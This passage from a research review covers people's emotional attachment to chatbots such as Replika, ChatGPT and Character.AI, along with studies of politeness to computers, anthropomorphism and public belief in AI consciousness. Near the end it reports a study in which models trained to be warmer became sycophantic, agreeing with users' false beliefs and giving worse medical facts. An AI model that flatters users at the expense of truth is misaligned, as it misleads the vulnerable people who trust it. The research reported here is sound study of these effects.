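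A 50-year-old woman used that control after a quarrel with her Replika. She had asked whether it should advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally, and it replied that it wanted a week or two of holiday. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory.

The term does not fit everyone. About half of the Replika users interviewed attributed genuine human qualities to their chatbot, and many ChatGPT users had no deep attachment. But it does describe a group of people who don't fit a simple division into tool users and believers. The man with the virtual child, for example, would be among the sceptics on a questionnaire about beliefs but among the most devoted users on one about love.

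### Stories of people who began with a task

The interviewees' uses overlapped more than the survey's rankings might suggest. Fourteen of the fifteen Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed used it primarily for companionship, but about half also used it for practical tasks, such as getting help with writing or practising a language. Thirteen of the fifteen ChatGPT users used it mainly as a tool, but about a third had also come to use it as a confidant or counsellor.

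Some people who first used a chatbot for practical tasks could say when they began turning to it for emotional support. One man began asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later found himself confiding in it about how he was coping. Another turned to it when he moved to a city where he knew nobody. In both cases, the man's circumstances had changed and he already used the chatbot for other things.

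People can also come to rely on AI without feeling affection for it. A 32-year-old woman started using ChatGPT for her studies and ended up using it for everything, until she felt lazy and unable to think for herself. She depended on it as someone might depend on a satnav, without being attached to it.

Romantic relationships with chatbots can also start with practical use. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Many members describe chatbots as their partners, and some had bought wedding rings. Much of the discussion in the community's most viewed posts was about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The researchers concluded from these posts that the relationships tend to emerge from practical use rather than from a deliberate search for a companion.

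That finding doesn't give the share of all members, because popular posts are a poor sample of members' experiences, just as the online posts behind Zao-Sanders's ranking were a poor sample of AI use. The community also includes only people who developed a relationship with an AI or are interested in such relationships, since those who drafted a report with ChatGPT and felt nothing have no reason to join.

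A survey of people who are attached to an AI can't show how often tool use leads to attachment, even if every one of them responds. Suppose a million people use a chatbot for work and 1,000 of them grow attached to it, while another 500 people seek an AI partner and find one. Two-thirds of the attached people would have started with work, but only 0.1 per cent of the people who used the chatbot for work would have become attached. To measure that rate, researchers have to follow tool users over time.

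### What the ChatGPT logs show over time

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed people over time. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions for an LLM to check conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or the chatbot calling the user "honey" or "sweetie". They applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them.

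The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Each day they identified its 1,000 heaviest users, added any new ones to a group of "power users" and kept tracking them. Signs of emotional use were more common among power users than among randomly chosen voice users, and some were more than twice as common.

The power users also differed greatly from one another. Among about 6,000 who spoke mostly English, most talked to ChatGPT in a fairly neutral way and rarely or never showed most of the signs, so heavy use doesn't guarantee emotional use. A sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

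The researchers then fitted a straight line to each person's daily record, which covered up to three months, to see whether the signs grew more or less frequent. The line was flat or sloped down for most people and clearly rose for a small number. This counts against the idea that long use of a chatbot steadily turns a tool user into an emotional one.

However, it doesn't rule out a change in these people's first weeks with ChatGPT, because they were already among the heaviest users when the researchers began to follow them. The researchers also couldn't tell why some people's emotional use rose. Those users may have been responding to a warmer chatbot, or to something in their own lives, such as losing a job. Spoken conversations set off most of the classifiers between three and ten times as often as typed ones, so the results may not apply to people who type.

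### A four-week trial

Logs can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the character of the people who choose to use it, so the same collaboration ran an experiment, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study.

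The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text only, a professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal topic, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked.

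There were four outcomes, all measured by questionnaire:

- loneliness;
- time and contact with other people;
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, which includes distress at being separated from it;
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. If personal conversation produces attachment, people assigned personal topics should have ended up more dependent than those who discussed the history of technology. Some results still in circulation come from the first version, from March 2025, which linked personal topics with less dependence than open-ended conversation, and impersonal topics with more dependence among heavy users.

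People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the outcomes, whichever condition they were in. On average, participants spent little more than the required five minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Because participants chose to spend the extra time, the result can't show that it harmed them. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial were more likely to show emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that part of the difference existed before the trial.

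The trial has other limits. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who did earned $100. Five minutes a day for a month is light use compared with that of Manoli and colleagues' participants, who used their chatbots for more than three hours a week. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one, which played word games while others talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

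### Changes in whom people would rather talk to

The four-week trial did change some people's preferences for confiding in a human or an AI, which its main outcomes did not measure. The researchers asked about these preferences at the start and the end, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers from the same 981 people. Among those who discussed personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. In the group that chose its own topics, the changes were 5.4 and 9.5 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

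This is probably the most direct evidence on whether tool use leads to emotional use, because people were randomly assigned what to talk about. A month of personal conversation made people more eager to confide in a chatbot, but a month of impersonal conversation did not. Tool use may lead to emotional use mainly by giving people opportunities to say something personal.

Shi and colleagues think people who use a chatbot for tasks often come to find emotional support in it. They compare this to a friendship at work, in which two people collaborate on a task until one mentions a private worry and the other responds warmly. Someone who asks for help with a tense email may complain about the colleague who provoked it, and the chatbot may sympathise. The mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic saw something similar when long coaching conversations turned into companionship. But the main evidence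 that people commonly find support this way is the study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which can't show how common it is.

The title of their paper also goes further than the trial's findings. A person can consider a chatbot a good place to discuss a quarrel without feeling distress when it is unavailable. That would explain why preferences changed even though emotional dependence did not differ significantly between the groups. People may also prefer a chatbot as a confidant for practical reasons, such as its being available at three in the morning.

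In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on how much people's initial preference matters. They asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute typed conversation. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had originally chosen it.

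People differed from the outset, and those differences affected what they got out of the conversation. But tool users and emotional users don't seem to be two fixed types of person, because five minutes with a chatbot can move someone from one group towards the other, at least in what they say they would choose.

### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. A follow-up about a year later reached 439 of them, 108 of whom had stopped using the platform.

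The 331 who carried on described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words at the start and a year later, and an LLM sorted the descriptions. At the start, 43.8 per cent described the chatbots as a tool, assistant or system, and 40.2 per cent as a supportive companion. A year later, the figures were 40.5 and 42.3 per cent. The number of people whose descriptions fitted more than one kind of use grew from 153 to 180.

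A broader count, which includes any companionship-oriented use, rose from 173 people to 217, or from about half of the group to about two-thirds. This suggests that some people added companionship to what they were already doing, while few stopped seeing the chatbot as a tool. But it is hard to say how large the change was, because the broad count and the narrower category give such different impressions of it.

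People who had made chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives at the start of the study used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier companionship use. People who first came for companionship also later used chatbots more intensively. Telling a chatbot more about oneself at the start did not predict more companionship use later, which does not fit well with the idea that confiding draws people in.

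Zhang and colleagues interpret these patterns as forms of engagement that reinforce one another. They may be right, but the study has no experimental groups, and something else could cause both intensity and companionship. A long illness, for instance, could give someone more time to chat and then more need for company. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, and people who choose a platform full of fictional characters are an unusual group to search for tool users.

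### Two types or a continuum?

The best argument for two types of user is that the differences between them are large and persistent. Replika users and ChatGPT users differed widely in how much love they felt for the chatbot and how much of a mind they saw in it. Most of the heavy users whom Phang and colleagues followed kept roughly the same level of emotional use for weeks. On Character.AI, the people who used chatbots most for companionship tended to be the ones who still did a year later.

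But the comparison between Replika and ChatGPT was bound to produce a large gap, because the researchers recruited from the two extremes. Many people fall somewhere between a devoted Replika user and a programmer who opens ChatGPT only to fix code. Because the comparison left these people out, it can't show that users divide into two separate groups.

The products differ as well as the people. Replika lets users design a face, choose a name and say whether they want a friend or a romantic partner, and it encourages intimacy. Some of the gap in love between Replika and ChatGPT users must therefore come from the software. Nobody has yet taken a few hundred people who have used neither product, assigned half to Replika and half to ChatGPT for a year, and compared how fond they became.

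A few users account for much of the emotional use, but that doesn't settle whether they are a distinct type, because emotional use could vary continuously with a few people at the high end. Two distinct types would show up as two clusters with few people in between, whereas the published description of the ChatGPT logs gives a long tail. Researchers can always divide a continuum into groups. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, for example, sorted 404 regular users of companion chatbots into several archetypes in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*. Such groups can be useful for describing people even if they aren't separate kinds of person.

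Even in companion communities, many posts are not about the writer's relationship with a bot. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had several LLMs classify 5,504 posts from eight such communities on Reddit. The search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment, but only 45 per cent concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. A third of the posts about the writer's own bot contained no emotional language.

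The evidence fits a continuum better than two types of user. People differ in how readily they see a mind in a machine, and some are lonelier or more depressed than others, but these differences are modest, and tool users and emotional users overlap a great deal. Circumstances probably matter at least as much. Several of the people interviewed by Manoli and colleagues turned to a chatbot for comfort after a divorce, a move or a child's diagnosis. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that a 2022 study of Replika found people could form attachments to the chatbot when they were distressed and isolated and it offered them support.

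This conclusion is tentative, because nearly all the participants in these studies volunteered, and many were recruited from enthusiast groups or paid to take part. There may be a small group of people with a strong and lasting disposition to become attached to chatbots, which a survey of a few hundred people would be unlikely to detect. For most users, though, what they are using the chatbot for at the moment is more informative than which type of user they are. One 40-year-old Replika user kept two Replikas, a friend for emotional connection and a mentor to help with her goals, and she consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

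## Why do people react socially to software they know is not a person?

Many people thank a chatbot, confide in it or grow fond of it while knowing it is a program. Psychologists and philosophers have offered three main explanations. People may be following social habits without thinking. They may see human qualities in a program because they want to make sense of it or because they want company. Or they may be playing along with a fiction, as they do when they cry over a character in a film. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will respond socially to a chatbot and whether people will still do so once chatbots are ordinary.

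### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University set out to show that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply to computers the social rules they use with other people. Their best-known experiment tested whether people would be as tactful with a computer as they are with each other. If a teacher asks you how her lesson went, for example, you will probably answer more kindly than if somebody else asks.

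*Are people polite to computers* (1999) describes an experiment with 30 students. Each student worked alone at a desktop computer, which displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much the student already knew about each. The computer then gave a test with 12 multiple-choice questions. Whatever the students answered, it reported a score of 8 and displayed praise for its own teaching. Finally, the students rated the computer that had taught them on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten students entered their ratings on that same computer, ten used an identical computer in another room, and ten used paper.

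Students who rated the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on that same computer, compared with 4.5 when they answered on a different one. The ratings given on the same computer also varied less, as you would expect if some students were telling polite lies. Yet the researchers had given the computer no face or voice, and its text referred to it as "this computer", never "I".

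Nass and Moon, who reviewed this research in 2000, called such responses mindless. They meant that people have practised social behaviour such as politeness and returning favours so thoroughly that a few cues set it off before they consider whether it makes sense. Computers provide several of these cues, since they use words, respond to what people do and fill human roles such as teaching. People also responded this way to televisions, rating identical news reports more highly on a set labelled as a news specialist than on one labelled for news and entertainment. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation, because participants agreed that computers are not human and should not be treated as if they were.

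Reeves and Nass (1996) made the strongest version of the claim, writing that everyone's interactions with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural". They argued that because only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially for almost all of human history, the brain evolved to accept whatever behaves socially as real, and disbelief takes effort.

Habit may make people polite to a machine, but they can still treat it differently from someone they believe is human. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they were writing to a person in the next room. Those who believed this did more to establish a relationship.

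### The experiment thirty years later

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 young adults at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. Both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7, and their ratings varied by about the same amount. The original experiment had only ten people per group, so luck may have inflated the difference it found. The new sample was large enough to rule out an effect close to that size, but not a small one.

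Heyselaar thinks the effect depended on novelty. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. She points to other cases where enthusiasm faded. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. If she is right, people may stop responding socially to today's chatbots within a generation.

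Heyselaar also acknowledges a more mundane explanation. People used to cloud storage may have assumed that the two computers shared their data, and so been polite in both rooms. Both groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group did in the original study, which fits this explanation. But the scores would also fit if everyone honestly thought the computer was fairly good, and comparing the scores of Dutch and American students three decades apart is risky.

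A follow-up, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults under 30 but did find one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. The paper attributes the difference to familiarity, but people in their late forties have used computers for longer than most 20-year-olds have. If familiarity matters, it is probably familiarity in childhood. The people who showed the effect belong to roughly the same generation as the Stanford students, and may have kept the manners they learned when computers were new.

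These results weaken the evolutionary explanation more than the habit explanation, because an evolved response should not disappear in thirty years, while a learned one can differ between generations. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan argue that the theory needs expanding because people, technologies and the ways people use them have all changed. They suggest that people may develop social scripts specifically for machines. Someone who types "thanks, now half as long" to a chatbot may be following such a script, since few people would be so curt with a colleague.

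### Puzzling gadgets and the wish for company

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that whether people anthropomorphise something depends on what they know and what they want. People know more about human beings than about almost anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble humans. They also want to understand and predict what happens around them, and they want company. The theory therefore predicts that people will see more humanity in a chatbot if it talks like a person, if its behaviour puzzles them, or if they lack human contact.

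Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the part about puzzling behaviour in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). They first asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how far the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students whose computers went wrong more often tended to see more of a mind in them (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But people with unreliable computers may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

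In one study, 32 people rated 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky would do one or the other, and the description didn't mention a choice. On a scale from 1 to 7 for having a mind, intentions or emotions, people gave the unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. They also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings weren't just a result of liking those gadgets more. Still, both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so few of these people can have seriously believed that an alarm clock had intentions.

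The wish to predict could also explain Heyselaar's result. Once people know what a desktop computer will do, they gain little by imagining a mind inside it. Familiarity may not have the same effect with chatbots, because the same question can produce a different reply each time, and users can't see why.

Waytz and colleagues summarise earlier research in which lonely people were more inclined to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 review, adds that reminding people of their social connections can reduce this tendency. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* is the three-week trial in which some people talked to Replika and others played word games. Before it began, participants answered 20 questions about loneliness and rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". But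 among the 78 Replika users who finished, loneliness had almost no correlation with how human they later found the chatbot (0.03), while wanting company had a correlation of 0.40.

The players attributed some mental qualities to the word games too, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents. But players who wanted company did so no more than the others (a correlation of 0.07). The wish for company seems to matter only when the thing can plausibly provide it.

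Loneliness and wanting company are easy to confuse. Someone isolated for years may have come to distrust people and stopped looking for contact, while someone with plenty of friends may badly want to talk on a particular evening. This may be one reason loneliness alone does not reliably distinguish people who grow attached to chatbots from those who don't.

In the trial, the Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one week (1.95 against 1.46, on a scale from 1 to 5) and again after two, but the gap had disappeared by the end of the third week. The early difference doesn't fit the theory well, because if people humanise a chatbot to satisfy a need for company, the need should shrink as they use it. Talking to a chatbot may remind people of what they are missing, at least for a while.

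### Make-believe

Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that talking to a chatbot is like watching a horror film, where a viewer may grip the seat in fear but does not call the police. In their view, the user takes part in an elaborate pretence that the program has a life of its own, even between conversations. She can ask how its day was and enjoy the answer without believing it.

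The idea can also cover tool use. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction, and that people can still learn about the world from them. He calls this "prop-oriented" make-believe, in which people use a pretence to understand the prop itself. For example, someone who says that a town is on the heel of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot in order to say where the town is. The MIT programmers whom Turkle heard saying that their chess program felt threatened may likewise have been using a convenient fiction.

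In a 2026 paper covered in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, the philosopher Tom Roberts applies the make-believe account to a puzzle about attachment. People can be fond of a chatbot for months, yet have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off, and they do not worry that it is bored while they are at work. Roberts argues that they know little is morally at stake, just as a reader who closes a novel knows she has not harmed the heroine.

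This is a philosopher's observation about how people behave, and he offers no survey to support it. Manoli and colleagues' interviews with heavy users give it mixed support. The man who described himself as married to his Replika called their world make-believe, which fits the account. But the ChatGPT user said that deleting the app would feel like killing it, and so seems to expect the guilt that the philosopher says is missing.

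Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot can advise a user about her own divorce. Roberts accepts that these fictions mix the real with the imaginary, and he warns that a friendly character may persuade people of things that are false. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) grants that the make-believe account offers insight but argues that it does not remove worries about dependency, exploitation or delusion. This is surely right, since people can lose sleep and money over a game even when they know it is only a game.

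### How to tell the explanations apart

Theories based on habit, motive and make-believe predict different reactions in at least four situations. The predictions in the table are partly inferences, since the theories were not written with all these tests in mind.

| Situation | Habit | Motive | Make-believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second task distracts the user | Social response continues or grows | No clear prediction | Social response weakens, if imagining takes attention |
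| The technology becomes familiar | Social response continues, unless people learn new habits | Social response weakens as the program becomes predictable | Social response continues while the fiction is enjoyable |
| The user wants company | No difference | Stronger social response | Little difference, except that the user may play more often |
| The user has to delete the chatbot | Reluctance that the user finds hard to justify | Guilt, if the user thinks it has feelings | Perhaps sadness, but no guilt |

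In an experiment by the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee (2010), participants liked a computer more when it flattered them than when it made generic comments, but the flattery also made them more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. Doubting the computer apparently took more attention than believing it, as Reeves and Nass would have predicted.

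Wanting company made a difference in the Replika trial, which supports the explanation based on motive. The politeness replication is evidence against the idea that people react socially out of a universal and permanent habit. The evidence on deletion is mostly anecdotal, but better evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could ask people to delete a chatbot after a month, and record separately whether they felt sad and whether they felt they had done something wrong.

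The explanations probably apply to different responses. Habit is the most natural explanation for typing "please" to a chatbot that is fixing a spreadsheet. The wish for company better explains why people who badly want to talk see more feeling in the replies than people who don't. Make-believe fits the couple expecting a virtual child. If the causes do differ, a finding that people no longer spare a desktop computer's feelings is weak evidence about whether they will stop falling in love with chatbots.

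### Fluent replies

Nass and his colleagues removed nearly every human cue from their computer, but today's chatbots produce such cues in ordinary use. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, read 2,000 ChatGPT replies to members of the public, along with replies to 100 prompts designed to bring out humanlike language. They identified 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour. Some were emotional, such as "Glad you enjoyed it!", but many were routine, such as "I apologize for the confusion". Even disclaimers can sound human, as in "As an AI language model, I can understand that".

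The study doesn't show how common such language is, because the researchers chose half of the 2,000 replies for containing words like "I" and "you". They also didn't test how users react to it, which requires varying a chatbot's manner and comparing people's responses.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (April 2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, most of them students, type questions to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's manner at a minimal, medium or maximal level.

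For 58 participants, the instructions varied the chatbot's warmth (how friendly it was) and competence (how capable and coherent it was). For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). A chatbot may do neither, so the instructions could change only what its replies expressed. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations of levels, and then rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

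The table gives the average change in rating when a trait rose from minimal to maximal. A dash means the trait had no significant effect.

| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust | Closeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.53 |
| Competence | – | +2.31 | +0.41 | +3.02 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | – | +0.27 | – |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.24 | +0.87 |

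Warmth most affected how human the chatbot seemed, while competence most affected how much people trusted it. This fits the comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users, who differed greatly in love for their chatbots but hardly at all in willingness to take their advice.

Moving from minimal to medium warmth raised human-likeness by about a point, while moving from medium to maximal added only 0.3, which could be due to chance. A company that wanted its chatbot to seem less human would therefore have to make it rather cold, since toning down an effusive manner to a friendly one would achieve little.

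These results support the idea that people draw on their knowledge of humans when a program resembles one. Participants found the least coherent versions no more human than the others, so the results don't support the idea that puzzling behaviour makes a chatbot seem more human. But this is a weak test of that idea, because a chatbot can be incompetent in predictable ways.

The empathy results are less solid than they look in the table. The instructions meant to vary cognitive empathy changed participants' ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, while the instructions meant to vary affective empathy changed those same ratings by 0.46. Participants evidently did not separate the two kinds as the researchers intended. Kadambi and colleagues also write that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no statistically significant interaction between warmth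 and competence in ratings of how human it seemed.

Participants also judged each version after two exchanges, so their answers reflect first impressions rather than attachment. Meeting nine versions in a row probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses one moderately warm chatbot for a year.

### Personal topics

Kadambi and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant a topic to ask about, either factual (biology or nineteenth-century American history) or personal (relationships or a healthy lifestyle). Among participants who used the versions that varied in warmth and competence, those with a personal topic gave the chatbot higher ratings than those with a factual one for human-likeness (4.09 versus 3.32) and closeness (2.51 versus 1.68). Ratings for trust and usefulness did not differ significantly.

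This is consistent with the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, in which personal conversation made people more willing to confide in an AI and impersonal conversation did not. But the evidence from Kadambi and colleagues is modest. No two of their four topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The average closeness rating of 2.51 was also well below the middle of the seven-point scale, so participants generally did not feel very close to Gemini after a few questions about a boyfriend.

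Personal topics may prompt social reactions partly by changing the chatbot's replies. An LLM has more occasion to express sympathy when answering a question about a break-up than one about cell division. To separate the effect of the topic from that of the reply, researchers could have people ask about a break-up and receive dry, factual answers.

### Memory and constant availability

The effect of memory is harder to judge, because a chatbot has little to remember after two exchanges. The three-week study in which people gradually lost interest in a chatbot dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. But in the later survey of Character.AI users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, people who stayed for a year increasingly used it for companionship. Better memory could explain part of the difference. You have more reason to keep talking to a chatbot that asks how your mother's operation went than to one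 that reminds you that it isn't a person by asking your name again. But newer chatbots also write better, and the people who stayed for a year don't include those who tired of Character.AI and left. A cleaner test would give everyone the same chatbot and switch its memory off for half of them.

Researchers have offered more arguments than experiments about the effect of a chatbot's constant availability. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (2026) compares always-available chatbots to the favourite television programmes and digital pets that people turn to when they lack human company. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) suggests that lonely people may approach companion chatbots as safe, uncritical substitutes that are always there. This is plausible, particularly because friends are often asleep or at work, and the people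 who found Replika most human were those who wanted company "right now". A company could test the idea by closing its chatbot at night for a random half of its users and measuring whether they became less attached.

### Flattery and the cost of warmth

People respond to flattery even when they have reason to discount it. In a 1990s experiment, B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people reacted as positively to a computer's flattery as to praise they believed was sincere. LLMs can flatter much more effectively than a program with stock compliments, because they can praise the particular essay or decision a user has just described. They can also flatter by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth.

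Training a model to be warm appears to make this worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had an LLM rewrite chatbot replies in a warmer style. They told it to validate the user's feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, use an inclusive "we" and preserve every factual detail. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models.

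The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes could be harmful. The errors included false facts, bad medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. The models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Yet they did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

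People who are being kind often soften or withhold unwelcome facts, and a model trained to write like them may pick up this tendency along with the tone. This seems likelier than the models learning these errors from the examples, since the rewriting was supposed to leave the facts alone. Developers might avoid the problem by adding training examples that are both kind and blunt about the facts.

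In their experiment, Kadambi and colleagues produced warmth with instructions instead of training, and it raised trust by 0.6 points. If warmth from training has the same effect, users will trust a chatbot slightly more after training that has made it less reliable. The risk is greatest for affective users, because a warm model is most likely to agree with a mistaken user who is upset and wants comfort.

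## What leads a user to ascribe a mind to a chatbot?

Some people not only react socially to a chatbot but also believe it has a mind. In November 2026 about one American adult in six thought that some existing AI was sentient, and many more will say that a chatbot knows or remembers things. How much of a mind people ascribe to a chatbot depends partly on how others describe the technology and partly on what they have seen it do. Their feelings may matter too, but researchers have barely begun to test whether affection for a chatbot leads people to believe it has a mind or the other way round.

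### How many people think AI is conscious

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (it clearly has none) to 100 (it clearly has some). About two-thirds chose a number above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

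Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* overstated a survey's findings when it reported that most people believe LLMs have conscious experiences "just like humans". Someone who chose 2 out of 100 counted towards the two-thirds majority, although they may only have meant that they couldn't rule out consciousness.

A later survey shows how much this matters. In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to 410 American adults for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). This time 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but the median was 6, so at least half rated ChatGPT within five points of the bottom of the scale. The average was 21.5 because a minority gave much higher ratings.

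Asking people outright whether any AI is sentient gives a lower figure. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 1,344 American adults, about 17 per cent of whom thought some current AI was sentient. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) gives figures of 18 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and one in five in 2023. With a margin of error of about three points, these results show no clear change. The question also covers any AI, so some of the 17 per cent may have been thinking of a robot or a secret military system rather than a chatbot.

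The institute did find that more people came to see AI as having emotions and feelings between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 the figures had fallen back to their 2021 level. Colombatto's surveys also showed a decline in how many people saw ChatGPT as at all conscious. The share who gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33 per cent to 43 per cent in about a year. That comparison is less reliable because people in the later survey also answered quiz questions, supposedly with ChatGPT's help.

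A minority of people in the United States believe in AI sentience, and that share hasn't grown as chatbots have spread. The belief is more common among heavy users of companion chatbots, such as the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed.

### Why people grant thinking more readily than feeling

Most people see ChatGPT as intelligent but unfeeling. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants about twenty more mental states, again on a scale from 1 to 100. States related to intelligence, such as planning and knowing, averaged 59, while those related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people for *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. They rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, but below everything else on the list except robots for experience.

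One likely reason is that a chatbot's replies display some capacities directly. If it plans a train journey correctly and takes into account that you hate early starts, it has done something that looks very much like reasoning and remembering. Its replies can't directly show that the chatbot itself hates early starts, because a program trained on human writing could claim to hate them whether or not it felt anything.

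Ordinary language adds to the difference in how readily people ascribe memory and hunger to an LLM. People have talked about a computer's memory for decades, so they can agree that an LLM can remember things without believing it has a mind. Hunger and tiredness, by contrast, seem to need a body.

People may group some kinds of thinking with feeling when they judge an LLM's mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 470 people rate LLMs on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. They found three groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, which they called cognitive (average rating 4.60), emotional (1.75) and physiological (1.12). The cognitive group included reasoning, knowing, remembering and doing computations. But the "emotional" group included having thoughts, holding beliefs, having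 intentions and being self-aware, which aren't emotions.

These participants seem to have separated what they could see an LLM do from what would have to happen inside it. They were fairly willing to say that it reasons about things but very unwilling to say that it has thoughts. In the 2007 Harvard survey, however, thought fell under agency, along with planning and memory. Respondents to that survey were comparing people, animals and a robot, and it is hard to imagine a person reasoning without having thoughts. LLMs may have led people to separate the two.

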